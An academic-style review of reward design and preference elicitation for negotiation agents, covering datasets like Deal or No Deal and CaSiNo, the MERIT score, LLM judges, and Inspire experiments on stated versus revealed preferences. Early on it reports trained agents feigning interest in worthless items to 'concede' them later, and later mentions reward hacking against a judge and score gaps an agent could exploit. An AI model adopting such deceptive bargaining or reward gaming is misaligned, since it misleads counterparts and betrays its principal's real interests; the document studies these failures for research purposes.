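In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) had pairs of online workers divide five to seven books, hats and balls by typing messages. A program gave each player random item values that made the whole collection worth 10 points, and players who failed to agree scored 0. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the 5,808 conversations they collected. They then trained one copy further by having it negotiate with a fixed copy, using the points it won as its reward.

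The strongest version, which also simulated how the conversation might continue before sending a message, beat its practice partner by 8.3 points to 4.2. With people, it reached a deal only 57.2% of the time, compared with 76.5% for the network that only imitated. Counting failed negotiations as 0, it averaged 4.6 points and the imitator 4.7, so its harder bargaining gained it nothing. It tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, and people walked away. The trained agents also learned to feign interest in worthless items so they could "concede" them later. The reward is the same whether points are won honestly or by deceit, so an agent can't learn from it that its principal would object to the deceit.

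In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, He, Chen and colleagues (2018) wanted richer conversations about real goods. Their CraigslistBargain dataset has 6,682 conversations based on 1,402 advertisements from the classifieds website Craigslist. They gave the buyer a target of 50%, 70% or 90% of the listed price. A buyer who paid the target price or a seller who got the listed price received a reward of 1. Both received 0 at the midpoint between those two prices, and the reward changed linearly with the price. If there was no deal, both received −1.

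One television was listed at $275, and the buyer's target was $192, so the midpoint was $233.50. A sale at $225 gave the buyer a reward of about 0.2 and the seller about −0.2. A buyer who paid $275 would get −1, the same as for no deal. This amounts to assuming that the listed price is every buyer's reservation price, although nobody asked the buyers whether the television was worth that much to them.

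The agents trained on this reward got their full target whenever they made a deal, but they made one with people only 22% or 31% of the time, depending on the design. Pairs of people reached a deal 91% of the time. In one version, three sentences made up 81.6% of everything the agent wrote. If each failure counts as −1, as it did in training, the two agents averaged −0.56 and −0.38 with people. An agent that imitated people's moves and split the difference on price averaged about −0.08, which is a better score on the reward the other two were trained to maximise.

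The third dataset, *CaSiNo* (Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021), contains 1,030 conversations between participants playing campers, who divide three packages each of food, water and firewood. A program assigned each participant's priorities at random, and participants made up reasons for them, such as a long hike that required extra water. Each package of a participant's top item earned 5 points, the second item 4 and the third 3, while walking away earned 5 in total. One participant wrote "We do not care for fire", yet each package of firewood still earned them 60% as much as a package of water. An agent trained on these points would bargain for firewood that its principal had no use for. The paper doesn't train such an agent. It cites the degenerate behaviour of earlier agents as a reason to improve the human conversations, and participants were therefore shown a tutorial on negotiating.

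### The practice partner

These failures may come from the simulated partner as well as the reward. In *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) blame the partner that *Deal or No Deal?* used for training. About 80% of the human conversations ended in agreement, so a network that imitates them agrees to almost anything. In one example it accepts a split that gives it 0 points out of 10. An agent that practises against such a partner never learns that people sometimes walk away.

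They tried two remedies. The first replaced the agent's points with a fairness formula, based on one that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. It subtracts three quarters of the gap between the two sides' points, whoever is ahead:

$$U = x - 0.75\,\lvert x-y\rvert$$

where *x* is the agent's points and *y* the other side's. Winning by 8 points to 0 is therefore worth only 8 − 6 = 2, while an even split of 5 each is worth 5. The second remedy kept the points but changed the partner to an agent already trained to be selfish, and gave both sides 0 if a conversation reached 20 messages. Each agent then had nearly 100 conversations with people.

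| Reward | Practice partner | Agent's points | Person's points | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | Imitator | 5.58 | 4.70 | 19.8% |
| Own points | Selfish agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 9.7% |
| Fairness formula | Imitator | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.2% |

Practising against the tougher partner halved the failures without any change to the reward, so much of the problem came from how the agents practised. The agents' own points didn't differ significantly, and the gains went mainly to the people. The fairness formula also prevented failures, but it did so by adding a concern for the other side that the principal may not share. A tenant's agent trained on it would lose reward for getting a better deal than the landlord.

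### Learning a reward from comparisons

Instead of choosing the number, researchers can infer it from people's judgements. The usual method is to show people two outcomes, ask which is better, and fit the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each outcome a hidden score θ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j)=\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

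If one outcome scores 2 and the other 1, people are expected to choose the first 73% of the time. If the scores are equal, they are expected to choose each outcome half the time. Leahu and colleagues' agent models its user's errors in much the same way, but with a normal distribution instead of exponentials.

Training produces thousands of new deals that nobody has judged. To score those too, the researcher defines each deal's score, θ, as a weighted sum of features that software can measure, and finds the weights that make the choices people made most probable.

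Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback*, used this method to build a score for buyers called HAMBA. They renamed it MERIT in a longer version, *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026). First, language models bargained over nine kinds of product, from wine to drones. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then read 20 pairs of these dialogues and chose the better one from the buyer's point of view. In ten pairs both buyers got the item they wanted, and in the other ten the two dialogues ended with different items. The score has three features:

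$$\begin{aligned}
\text{consumer surplus} &= \frac{\text{WTP}-\text{price}}{\text{WTP}-\text{cost}}\\[4pt]
\text{negotiation power} &= \frac{\text{first price}-\text{price}}{\text{first price}-\text{cost}}\\[4pt]
\text{acquisition ratio} &= \text{similarity of the item bought to the item wanted}
\end{aligned}$$

The cost is the seller's. To measure similarity, a program converts descriptions of the two items into long lists of numbers and compares them, giving a perfect match a score of 1.

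In one sample pair of dialogues, both buyers want a camera that is listed at $550 and cost the seller $400, and both are willing to pay up to $500. The first buyer pays $500 and the second pays $450. The second dialogue scores 0.50 higher on consumer surplus and 0.33 higher on negotiation power, and the two tie on similarity. With the published weights of 1.0139, 0.8812 and 1.1049 for these measures, the second dialogue's total score is 0.80 higher, so about 69% of raters should prefer it.

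That percentage is only illustrative, because Oh and colleagues rescaled the fitted weights to add up to 3. Rescaling doesn't change which dialogue scores higher, but it removes information about how consistently the raters chose. If the original weights were three times as large as the rescaled ones, the model would have predicted 92%.

The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well a score fits the raters' choices. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a score that perfectly separates the pairs where raters chose the first dialogue from those where they chose the second. The full score reached 0.80, and profit alone reached 0.68.

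### The score of a single deal

Suppose a seller first asks $500 for an item that cost $300. The buyer's WTP is $430, they agree on $400, and it is exactly the item the buyer wanted. The consumer surplus is 30/130 = 0.23, the negotiation power is 100/200 = 0.50 and the similarity is 1, so

$$1.0139\times 0.231+0.8812\times 0.50+1.1049\times 1 = 1.78$$

Other prices for the same item give these scores:

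| Price | Consumer surplus | Negotiation power | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 (seller's cost) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| $400 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 1.78 |
| $430 (buyer's WTP) | 0 | 0.35 | 1.41 |
| $500 (asking price) | −0.54 | 0 | 0.56 |
| No deal | – | – | 0 |

At $500 the buyer pays $70 more than the item is worth to them, yet the deal scores higher than walking away. Under this formula, walking away scores higher only when the price is above about $546. If the software counts negative surplus as zero, as the feature's description suggests, the deal at $500 scores even higher, at 1.10. The simulated buyers refuse such prices only because they have a separate instruction not to exceed their budget. Training an agent on this score without that rule would teach it to accept prices above what the item is worth to the buyer.

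The table also shows that consumer surplus and negotiation power both fall steadily as the price rises. For any one item, the score therefore ranks deals in the same order as price does. The improvement in AUC from 0.68 to 0.80 probably comes mostly from pairs in which the buyers bought different items.

### Prompting and fine-tuning with the score

Oh and colleagues put the formula in the buyer's prompt and told the model to guess the seller's cost and aim for a high score. They compared this with an ordinary prompt that asks the model to reason before acting, and with a fixed schedule that raises the buyer's offers linearly from half the budget to the full budget. For single items, the average score of five older models rose from 1.16 with the ordinary prompt to 1.58 with the formula. For six newer models, facing a different seller, it rose from 1.58 to 1.75.

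An agent that has read the formula should score better on it, so profit is stronger evidence than its score. In the next table, profit is the budget minus the price, or 0 if there was no deal.

| Buyer | Method | Score | Deals | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Ordinary prompt | 1.85 | 99.6% | $22.50 |
| | Fixed schedule | 1.42 | 50.4% | $25.10 |
| | Formula in prompt | 2.03 | 99.1% | $30.70 |
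| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Ordinary prompt | 1.46 | 99.8% | $6.10 |
| | Fixed schedule | 1.86 | 67.1% | $40.60 |
| | Formula in prompt | 1.78 | 99.8% | $19.60 |

The formula raised profit for both models, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned twice as much again with the fixed schedule. For GPT-5.1, the fixed schedule earned more money than the ordinary prompt but scored much lower. This follows from the arithmetic above, since any deal for the desired item gets 1.10 points before price is counted.

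The human judgements may not have caused the improvement, either. Another test replaced the formula with an instruction to consider the seller's likely minimum price and flexibility. On single items, GPT-4o scored 1.12 with the ordinary prompt, 1.61 with the formula and 1.64 with the instruction. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 1.71, 1.76 and 1.83 respectively. Most of the benefit seems to come from getting the model to consider the seller, which requires no survey. However, the two methods aren't fully independent, because a language model wrote the instruction after reading dialogues produced with the formula.

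Oh and colleagues used the survey answers to select the dialogues that raters preferred, then fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, to predict what the buyer did next in them. When the buyer could choose among several items, its score rose from 0.99 to 1.46 and its deal rate from 65% to 93%. With a single item, the score barely changed, from 1.325 to 1.332. This training imitates the preferred buyers and does not use the fitted weights. Neither version of the paper reports reinforcement learning with the score as the reward, which would more directly test whether an agent can exploit gaps in the score.

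### Whose preferences the weights contain

The buyers in these dialogues were language models, and the researchers chose their WTP without eliciting it from anyone. The 2025 version lists one budget for each kind of product, so the buyer's WTP is $500 for both a DSLR camera listed at $550 and an action camera listed at $250. A buyer who pays the full asking price for the action camera gets a consumer surplus of 0.71, and the deal scores 1.37. Buying the DSLR they wanted for $500 scores 1.40, only slightly more, though a photographer with no use for an action camera would not rate the two deals so similarly.

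The raters judged other people's bargains without spending their own money or receiving the camera, so their answers are evidence of what people think a buyer should want. Oh and colleagues kept only raters who gave the expected answer to a check question in at least seven of the first ten pairs. Some such filter is necessary, but the check was part of the question about which negotiation was more favourable to the buyer. If the expected answer was the cheaper deal, the filter also removed attentive raters who cared about something besides price.

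Similarity between descriptions is a poor measure of worth. It rates a budget smartphone (0.77) as closer to the flagship phone the buyer wants than a gaming phone at twice the price (0.74), and it rates a drawstring bag and a backpack as equally good substitutes for a leather bag. The similarities also never fall below 0.56, so moving from the worst substitute to the desired item adds only about 0.48 to the score. Similarity can change the ranking of completed deals the least, even though it has the largest of the three weights. A weight's effect depends on the range of values it applies to, which is also why the tenant's importance ratings went wrong.

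A single set of weights also has to represent everyone's preferences. A photographer replacing a broken DSLR may accept only another DSLR, while a parent buying a child's first camera may care only about the price. The fitted weights lie between the two and may suit neither. Since each rater judged 20 pairs, researchers could fit separate weights to half of a person's answers and test whether they predict the other half better than the shared weights do.

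The number of raters is uncertain. The 2025 version reports 20 participants and the 2026 version reports 180, but the weights are identical to four decimal places. The smaller figure may be the number per product, since 20 people for each of the nine products would make 180.

Comparisons can also come from decisions that people make for themselves. *Sequential Resource Trading Using Comparison-Based Gradient Estimation* (Murthy, Karabag and Topcu, 2024) treats each accepted or refused trade as a comparison between what a person has now and what they would have afterwards. Each refusal rules out about half of the remaining directions in which the person's utility might be rising. The paper's program uses these comparisons to learn about the other side, not to train an agent, but a tenant's approvals and refusals could give the tenant's own agent the same kind of data. The method assumes that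 people accept every trade that makes them better off, but someone holding out for a better offer will refuse some of these trades.

### A language model as the judge

A user may find it easier to describe good bargaining than to compare dozens of dialogues. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3, an early large language model, to judge whether an agent's behaviour fitted such a description. The prompt contained an explanation of the task, the user's description or examples, the result of the latest negotiation, and a question about whether that result met the user's objective. A program turned the answer into a reward of 1 for yes or 0 for no, and the agent learned from this reward.

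The first test used the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Some people would refuse less than 30% of the money and others less than 60%, but few could state their own limit exactly. Labelling a few splits as acceptable or not is easier. With ten labelled examples, GPT-3 judged new splits about as well as a conventional program trained on the same examples. With only one example and a short explanation, GPT-3 stayed accurate, while the conventional program got worse. Without the explanation, GPT-3's accuracy fell by about 32% on average.

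In the books, hats and balls game, the user described a negotiating style, such as being versatile. Kwon and colleagues report that, on average across their tests, the resulting agents matched the user's objective 35% more accurately than agents trained with the baseline method. In a pilot with ten people, users rated their own agent as significantly closer to what they had asked for than an agent trained for a different objective. This is a weak test, because it shows that the description pushed the agent in the right direction but not how far.

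This reward's main weakness for bargaining is that it is only yes or no. If the tenant asks for "a long lease at a reasonable rent", the judge might accept 12 months at either 1,000 or 1,100 pounds, and the agent would gain nothing by negotiating the lower rent. The judge also has to decide what "reasonable" means, so a language model still supplies the missing valuation, as it does when an agent works from a vague prompt. And an agent that practises against a judge thousands of times may find answers that satisfy the judge but not the user, a problem known as *reward hacking*.

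Later work has also used language models to compare dialogues. Oh and colleagues had Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, choose between pairs of negotiations. It chose buyers with the formula in their prompt over buyers with the ordinary prompt in roughly 70% to 83% of comparisons. But the sample prompt for the judge includes the seller's private thoughts, including the lowest price the seller would take. The sample dialogues for human raters leave these out, and no real buyer could read them. The judge's agreement with the score is therefore weak evidence of what people would prefer.

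Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, do without human raters and model judges altogether. Their reward for a buyer is

$$R=\frac{\text{budget}-\text{price}}{|\text{budget}-\text{cost}|}$$

For the $400 deal above, this gives 0.23, the same as the consumer surplus in MERIT. The reward is 0 if there is no deal and −1 if the agent offers more than its budget. If the seller's cost is above the budget, every deal has a negative reward, so the agent learns to walk away. It would never learn this from the MERIT score alone.

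A model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 802 products from Amazon, at first opened with offers close to its full budget. Within about 12 rounds of training it had learned to open very low, and for the next eight or so its negotiations often ended in deadlock, much like those of the agents of 2017 and 2018. Then it learned to make concessions and argue for its offers, and it eventually won more surplus than models over ten times its size. One likely reason it got past the deadlock is that the software never let the simulated seller go below cost, so the model couldn't win just by refusing to raise its offer.

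This reward makes it hard to dispute whether the agent did well, but it works only for negotiations over a single price and only in simulations where the researchers know the seller's cost. It also depends entirely on the buyer's stated budget, so if the buyer has overstated their limit, the reward can count a losing purchase as a gain.

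## Whether people bargain by the values they stated

Prompts, scoring formulas and training rewards all start from values recorded before the talks. Those values are useful only if they match what the person wants once real offers arrive. Inspire, an online system that has run since 1996, is well suited to checking this because it stores users' stated values alongside the offers they make. Users state their values by dividing 100 points among the issues and rating the options.

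### Copying preferences onto a form

An agent can fail its principal before the bargaining starts by recording the principal's preferences incorrectly. In 2015 and 2016, researchers used Inspire to measure how often this happens when the agents are people. Students acted as agents for either a musician or a broadcasting company and negotiated a contract between the two. They had to agree on the number of concerts, the number of songs, the royalties and the signing bonus, and the options for these four issues allowed 240 possible contracts.

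The musician's agents read a description of the musician's priorities, with pictures showing how much each issue and option mattered. The first experiment used circles of different sizes, and the second used bars. Each agent then filled in Inspire's scoring form, giving the worst option on each issue 0 points and the best option that issue's full share of the 100 points. The researchers measured the circles and bars to work out what the scores should have been.

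They compared the two sets of scores in two ways. *Ordinal accuracy* (OA) checks only whether the agent put things in the right order. With *n* issues there are *n* rankings of options and one ranking of the issues themselves, so

$$OA=\frac{\text{number of rankings copied correctly}}{n+1}$$

*Cardinal inaccuracy* (CI) adds up the errors in points:

$$CI=\sum_{j}\bigl|w_j^P-w_j^A\bigr|+\sum_{j}w_j^P\sum_{k}\bigl|\bar v_{jk}^P-\bar v_{jk}^A\bigr|$$

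Here *P* marks the principal's figures and *A* the agent's, *w* is an issue's weight in points, and *v̄* is an option's score within its issue, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

Our tenant's true weights are 40 points for rent, 32 for the lease and 28 for furniture. An agent told that rent is "the main thing" might assign them 60, 20 and 20. It might also give rents of 900, 1,000, 1,100 and 1,200 pounds 60, 50, 20 and 0 points, when even steps would be 60, 40, 20 and 0. The agent ranks the options correctly within all three issues but ties the lease with furniture, so OA is 3/4. The weight errors add up to 20 + 12 + 8 = 40 points. The error on the 1,000-pound rent adds 40 × (50/60 − 40/60) = 6.7, which makes CI 46.7. CI counts each misplaced point of weight twice, once on the issue that gained it and once on the issue that lost it.

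An agent with a perfect OA can still make bad decisions. With weights of 60, 21 and 19 and evenly spaced values for rent, the agent would get every ranking right. But it would score offer B (900 pounds for 6 months) at 60 and offer A (1,050 pounds for 12 months) at 51, although the tenant prefers A.

Only 21.8% of the 174 musician's agents in the first experiment and 22.4% of the 161 in the second copied all five rankings correctly, even though it is easy to see that one bar is taller than another. The average OA was about 0.64 with circles and 0.65 with bars, and around 7% of agents got every ranking wrong.

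Between 70% and 80% of agents ranked the options correctly on concerts, royalties and the bonus, where more was always better or always worse for the musician. Fewer did so on songs, because the musician preferred 14 songs to both 11 and 15. Agents did worst on the issue weights, which only 34.5% got right in the first experiment and 28% in the second. Two of the issues were equally important, which is easy to miss. The form also listed the last two issues in a different order from the description, and many agents apparently didn't notice. A builder could quickly fix the order on the form.

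Agents who had every ranking right also made much smaller errors in points. Agents shown bars were clearly more accurate than agents shown circles only if the circles' areas are taken as the right answer. A circle twice as wide as another has four times the area, so an agent who compares widths would split 90 points between two such issues 60 to 30, while one who compares areas would split them 72 to 18. In a later survey, 141 Polish students rated the broadcaster's circles. The ratings of 38 students fitted a scale on which the worst option scores 0. The other 103 scored each option as a fraction of the best one. On that scale, if the worst option's circle is half as large as the best one's, it gets half the points, and moving from the worst option to the best gains only half the issue's weight. This is another form of the range problem.

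In an earlier Inspire experiment, agents who had only words and pictures valued their final deals correctly on average, but their errors had a standard deviation of 15.45 points out of 100. The researchers found that the errors followed a bell curve, which means about a third of these agents misjudged their own deal by more than 15 points. Agents who also received the principal's numbers and used the system's analytical tools did significantly better than those who had no tools. The tools made no difference for agents who didn't have the numbers.

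An agent that receives a complete set of scores avoids these problems, because software can copy numbers without error. But few principals have such a set. A language model that reads "rent is the main thing" has the same task as the students but even less information, because it has no bar chart.

### What the errors did to the results

Agents with inaccurate scores also misread the negotiation. A move by the other side might look like a concession under the agent's scores but leave the musician worse off. In the first experiment, measured against the circles' areas, agents with at most one wrong ranking read 93% of moves correctly, compared with 83% for those with two or three. In the second experiment the figures were 86% and 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Agents with two or three wrong rankings in that experiment also misjudged offers by an average of about 13% of their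 value, or about 9 points.

The final deals suffered much less. The most accurate agents got significantly better contracts for the musician than the least accurate ones, but the agents in between mostly didn't differ from either. Accuracy also didn't significantly affect whether the deal was *efficient*, meaning that no other contract would have been better for one side without being worse for the other.

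The agreed contracts help explain this. Five of the 240 possible contracts accounted for half the deals in the first experiment and 60% in the second. Two agents with quite different scores could easily agree to the same popular compromise, and the other side also influenced the outcome. Errors showed up more in how the agents judged their own work. Agents who had worked from circles generally believed they had got more for the musician than they had. A principal who relied on the agent's report would therefore have been misled even when the contract was reasonable.

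This should only partly reassure the designer of an automatic agent. A student with a faulty scoring table can still sense that a contract is an obvious compromise, but a program that picks the highest-scoring offer will do so even when a wrong weight has distorted the scores.

### Stated weights and agreed terms

The musician's agents were copying another party's preferences, but in the Inspire case that Vetschera (2006) studied in *Preference Structures of Negotiators and Negotiation Outcomes*, users decided for themselves how much each issue mattered. A bicycle maker was buying parts from a supplier, and the two had to agree on price, delivery time, payment terms and the conditions for returning defective parts. The instructions specified which direction each side should prefer, such as a low price for the buyer, but gave no weights.

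Users had set up 2,990 such negotiations between October 1996 and September 2004. Vetschera analysed the 2,250 in which both sides took part, and 72.3% of those ended in a deal. On every issue, and for both sides, people who gave the issue more weight went on to get a better result on it. The table shows three of the estimates as the effect of raising a weight by 0.10.

| Issue and range | Buyer gives it 0.10 more weight | Seller gives it 0.10 more weight |
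|---|---|---|
| Price, $3.47 to $4.37 | 4.9 cents lower | 3.2 cents higher |
| Delivery, 20 to 60 days | 3.4 days sooner | 2.4 days later |
| Payment, 0 to 60 days after delivery | 6.3 days later | 4.5 days sooner |

These effects are far too consistent to be due to chance, but they aren't large. Buyers' weights for price had a standard deviation of 0.13, so a typical difference between two buyers changed the agreed price by about 6 cents in a 90-cent range. Both sides' weights, together with the direction and curvature of their option scores, explained between 24% and 32% of the variation in the agreed terms. Not all of the remaining variation means that people departed from their stated values, because skill, patience and the other side's messages also affect the agreed price.

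More telling evidence comes from users who had got their instructions wrong. Nearly a quarter of sellers entered scores that didn't rise steadily with the price, and a third made the equivalent mistake on delivery time. Their deals moved in the direction of these odd scores, which suggests the scores weren't typing errors. Users who had only mistyped would have bargained as the case told them to, and their results would have looked like everyone else's. *The Impact of Preference Structures in Multi-Issue Negotiations* (Vetschera, 2006) gives the example of buyers who assigned higher utility to a higher price and then behaved accordingly, apparently because they had misunderstood the case.

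This conclusion is weaker because Vetschera used each user's last entry, and Inspire lets users redo their scores during the talks. 23% of users did so at least once. About a third of the repeat entries came within ten minutes of the previous one, apparently to correct mistakes, but 42% came a week or more later, in negotiations that could last three weeks. Some people may therefore have entered their final scores after seeing what the other side would concede, so the bargaining could have shaped their stated values instead of the other way round. Repeating the analysis with first entries would show how much this matters, but the main result would probably hold because 77% of users made only one entry.

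Stated weights were much worse at predicting whether the two sides would agree at all. Vetschera measured conflict by multiplying the two sides' weights on each issue and adding the products. If buyer and seller both put 0.55 on price and 0.15 on each of the three other issues, the sum is 0.37. If the seller puts the 0.55 on payment terms instead, the sum is 0.21. The lower figure means less conflict, since each side can give way on the issue the other cares about most. On Vetschera's estimate, the first pair has about 1.55 times the second pair's odds of failing to agree, but the whole model explained only 3% of the variation in whether talks failed. An agent could use stated weights to look for trades, but would learn very little from them about how likely the talks were to fail.

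An average across thousands of people can also hide individuals who ignore their own scores. Gimpel's *Endogenous Preferences in Multi-Issue Bargaining* cites a 2004 working paper by Vetschera for the claim that behaviour contradicted the stated utility function in about 25% of cases. The figure doesn't appear in Vetschera's 2006 analysis of the Inspire data, and Gimpel doesn't specify whether a case is one offer or one person. Slips and bargaining tactics could account for many of the contradictions if a quarter of offers were inconsistent, but if a quarter of people were, the elicitation would have failed for a large minority of users. Designers shouldn't use 25% as an error rate until it's clear which was counted.

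### Why people turn down better deals

When two Inspire users reach an inefficient deal, the system shows them up to five alternatives that score at least as well for both and invites them to keep negotiating. In principle they risk nothing, because their existing deal stays in force as the minimum. *Negotiating Inefficient Compromises* (Cray and Kersten, 1999) examined 528 people who had reached agreement in the bicycle-parts case. Of these, 318 had an inefficient deal, and only 66 of the 318 (20.8%) accepted the invitation.

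Gimpel describes this figure as the share willing to accept the proposed improvements, but it is only the share who entered further talks. Of the 66 who did, 39.4% still didn't choose an efficient deal, which leaves about 40 people, or 13% of the 318, who did. Some of the others may have been willing to change the terms but had a partner who wasn't.

Distrust of the utility scores doesn't seem to explain why some users declined to continue. Of those who declined, 65.2% rated the scores as very or extremely useful, compared with 59.6% of those who continued, and the difference wasn't significant. Cray and Kersten also found that the decision wasn't affected by how friendly the other side had seemed, how many messages the user had sent, how long those messages were, or how much time was left. Users were more likely to continue if they had sent more offers, and more likely still if they had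 sent more offers with messages attached.

A refusal of this kind has at least four possible causes, each with different implications for an agent. The user's preferences may have changed since the start. The original scores may have been wrong. The user may care about something the scores leave out, such as not annoying a partner by reopening a settled contract. Users had a reason for this concern here, since their instructions said that the contract might begin a long-term relationship between the firms. Finally, the user may simply have been tired of negotiating.

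Wrong scores alone could produce the effect. An agent that had recorded too much weight for rent would rank offer B above offer A. If the tenant had agreed to A and the landlord then wanted to switch to B, the software would show the switch as an improvement for both sides. The tenant would rationally refuse, because they had preferred A all along.

### Offers that change what people want

Gimpel argues for the first cause, extending the endowment effect to things that people don't yet own. People who receive an offer may start to feel entitled to its terms, one issue at a time. They then judge later offers as gains or losses against that new reference point, and losses weigh more than gains.

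Suppose the landlord first offers 1,100 pounds for 12 months, unfurnished, and then 900 pounds for 6 months, furnished. The tenant's utility function scores the first offer at 0.45 and the second at 0.68. The second gains 0.27 on rent and 0.28 on furniture but loses 0.32 on lease length. If the tenant now feels entitled to the 12 months and gives losses double weight, the sum becomes 0.27 + 0.28 − 0.64 = −0.09, and they refuse an offer that scores 0.23 higher than the first. They might well have accepted it if the landlord had made it first.

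To test whether offers have this effect, Gimpel ran an experiment with students at the University of Karlsruhe in April 2005. Each student negotiated online over a flat with a program that played the landlord. They negotiated the rent and whether the flat would have a lift and a balcony. One group received only offers with a lift, a second only offers without a lift, a third only offers with a balcony, and a fourth only offers without a balcony. The program varied the other terms more or less at random.

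After the talks, a second landlord offered all the students the same contract. They then said how much the rent would have to change to make up for worse terms on the lift and on the balcony. Because the earlier offers had been assigned at random, the groups should have given similar answers unless those offers had changed how much the students cared about the lift and the balcony.

| What the landlord's offers contained | Students | Compensation for the lift (monthly rent) | Compensation for the balcony (monthly rent) |
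|---|---|---|---|
| Always a lift | 13 | 12.9 | 10.7 |
| Never a lift | 14 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Always a balcony | 7 | 28.5 | 31.3 |
| Never a balcony | 8 | 15.2 | 3.9 |

Students who had always been offered the lift wanted more than twice as much for giving it up, and the effect was even larger for the balcony. Both differences were significant at the 5% level, while the two differences that should be zero under Gimpel's theory were not significant.

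The groups are very small, though, and their averages are unsteady. In the last two rows, the groups' average valuations of the lift differ by 13.3, even though the landlord had treated the lift the same way with both. That gap is bigger than the 8.0 in the first two rows, which counts as evidence for the theory. Gimpel also used a more lenient test for the predicted differences than for the others. And the students' choices didn't affect their only reward, a lottery for 50 euros.

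Even if the result is real, something other than entitlement could explain it. A student who sees a lift in every offer may conclude that lifts are normal at this rent and that a flat without one should be much cheaper. In that case the offers have taught the student about the market, and a sensible agent would take that learning into account.

### Who made the offer

People may also value an offer less because of who made it. Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger described this in 1991 as *reactive devaluation*. In the best-known demonstration, researchers asked pedestrians in the United States about a proposal for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. Of those told that President Reagan had made the proposal, 90% thought it was even-handed or good for the United States, compared with 80% of those told it came from unnamed policy analysts and 44% of those told it came from the Soviet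 leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

The proposal was worded the same way each time, so a utility function that scores only the terms would give it one value, not the three that people gave it. But some of the suspicion is reasonable, because if the other side is keen on a term, it may know something about it that you don't. For example, a landlord who suddenly offers to include the furniture may be hoping that the tenant won't inspect it closely.

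In Inspire, the software proposed the improved deals, not the other party, so reactive devaluation is a poor explanation for why so many people rejected them. Reactive devaluation is more of a problem for an agent that passes on the landlord's offers and asks for a yes or no. The agent could first ask the tenant to compare two deals without mentioning who proposed either, then reveal the source and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the tenant can say why, and the reason may be a term the agent should check.

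Jared Curhan, Margaret Neale and Lee Ross studied how preferences change during face-to-face talks, which they called *dynamic valuation*. Gimpel notes that their work has a different psychological basis, the theories of dissonance and self-perception. In dissonance theory, people who have committed themselves to something play up its good points to feel at ease with the choice. In self-perception theory, people work out what they want partly by watching what they do. Under either theory, a tenant who has offered to take a flat unfurnished might come to believe that furniture never mattered much.

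Letting an agent negotiate should weaken some of these effects. A tenant who hasn't proposed anything has no proposal to justify, and can't feel entitled to an early offer with a 12-month lease if they never hear about it. Reporting every offer as it arrives would undo some of this benefit, but an agent that reports none can't ask the tenant about the offers that matter. It therefore makes more sense to report only the offers the agent might accept or is about to refuse for good.

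### Telling the explanations apart

Changed preferences would explain why people refused in Inspire, but Gimpel acknowledges that the refusals could also come from the effort of a new round of talks, reluctance to admit that one could have done better, or flaws in the way Inspire elicits utilities. Cray and Kersten's data give a small reason to doubt that changed preferences were the cause. If each offer shifts people's preferences a little, those who have been through the most offers should have drifted furthest from their original scores and should find the proposed improvements least attractive. But people who had sent more offers were more likely to continue. This fits well with the idea that most people who declined were tired of the exercise, though it hardly settles the matter, because those who sent more offers may just have been keener or less satisfied with the deal they had.

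Asking people to state their values again would separate the causes much better than any analysis of old deals. The table lists the results to expect if there is only one cause.

| Cause | Second answers a few minutes later, before any offers | Answers after the talks |
|---|---|---|
| The offers changed the person's preferences | Same as the first | Shifted toward terms the other side had offered |
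| The questions were too hard to answer precisely | Scattered around the first | Scattered about as widely as before the talks |
| The person made a slip | Corrected once they see its effect | Same as the corrected answers |
| The scores omit something the person cares about | Same as the first | Same as the first, but the person still refuses deals that score better |

Some people would show more than one pattern. If people often form preferences when asked about them, the second row isn't just noise to average away. A tenant with no settled view about lease length could give different answers before the talks and then adopt a view from the landlord's offers, which would look like the first row.

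When a person's bargaining doesn't match the values they stated, the agent's response should depend on the cause. If the person made a slip, the agent should correct the weight and continue. If the questions were too hard, it should widen its range for the weight and ask the person to choose between real offers. If the utility function omits something the person cares about, no change to the weights will help, and the agent has to ask what is wrong with the deal.

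A genuine change of mind is harder to handle because the agent must decide whether to follow the tenant's earlier or later values. If the tenant has learned something, such as how loud the road is when they visit the flat, the later values are clearly better. It is less clear that the agent should follow a change that comes only from having been offered something. Gimpel suggests warning users about this effect and asking for their preferences again at the end, before proposing any improvement. If the old preferences eventually return, the system should wait a good while after the deal before it proposes a better one. A tenant with an expiring offer can't always wait, but an agent can at least point out that they valued the lease at 240 pounds a month last week and seem to value it at 350 now.

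### How people feel about the deal

The scores omit, among other things, the experience of negotiating. In 2006 Curhan, Hillary Anger Elfenbein and Heng Xu published the *Subjective Value Inventory*, a 16-item questionnaire that measures how people feel after a negotiation. It covers the terms of the deal, the person's view of themselves (such as whether they lost face), the fairness of the process, and the relationship with the other side. An additive utility function over rent, lease and furniture covers only the terms, and the questionnaire measures how satisfied people are with those terms rather than how good they were.

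These feelings seem to last. Curhan, Elfenbein and Gavin Kilduff questioned people who had negotiated job offers, then questioned them again a year later. Those who had felt better about the negotiation were more satisfied with their pay and their job, and less inclined to leave. The economic value of the terms they had negotiated had no apparent effect on any of these outcomes.

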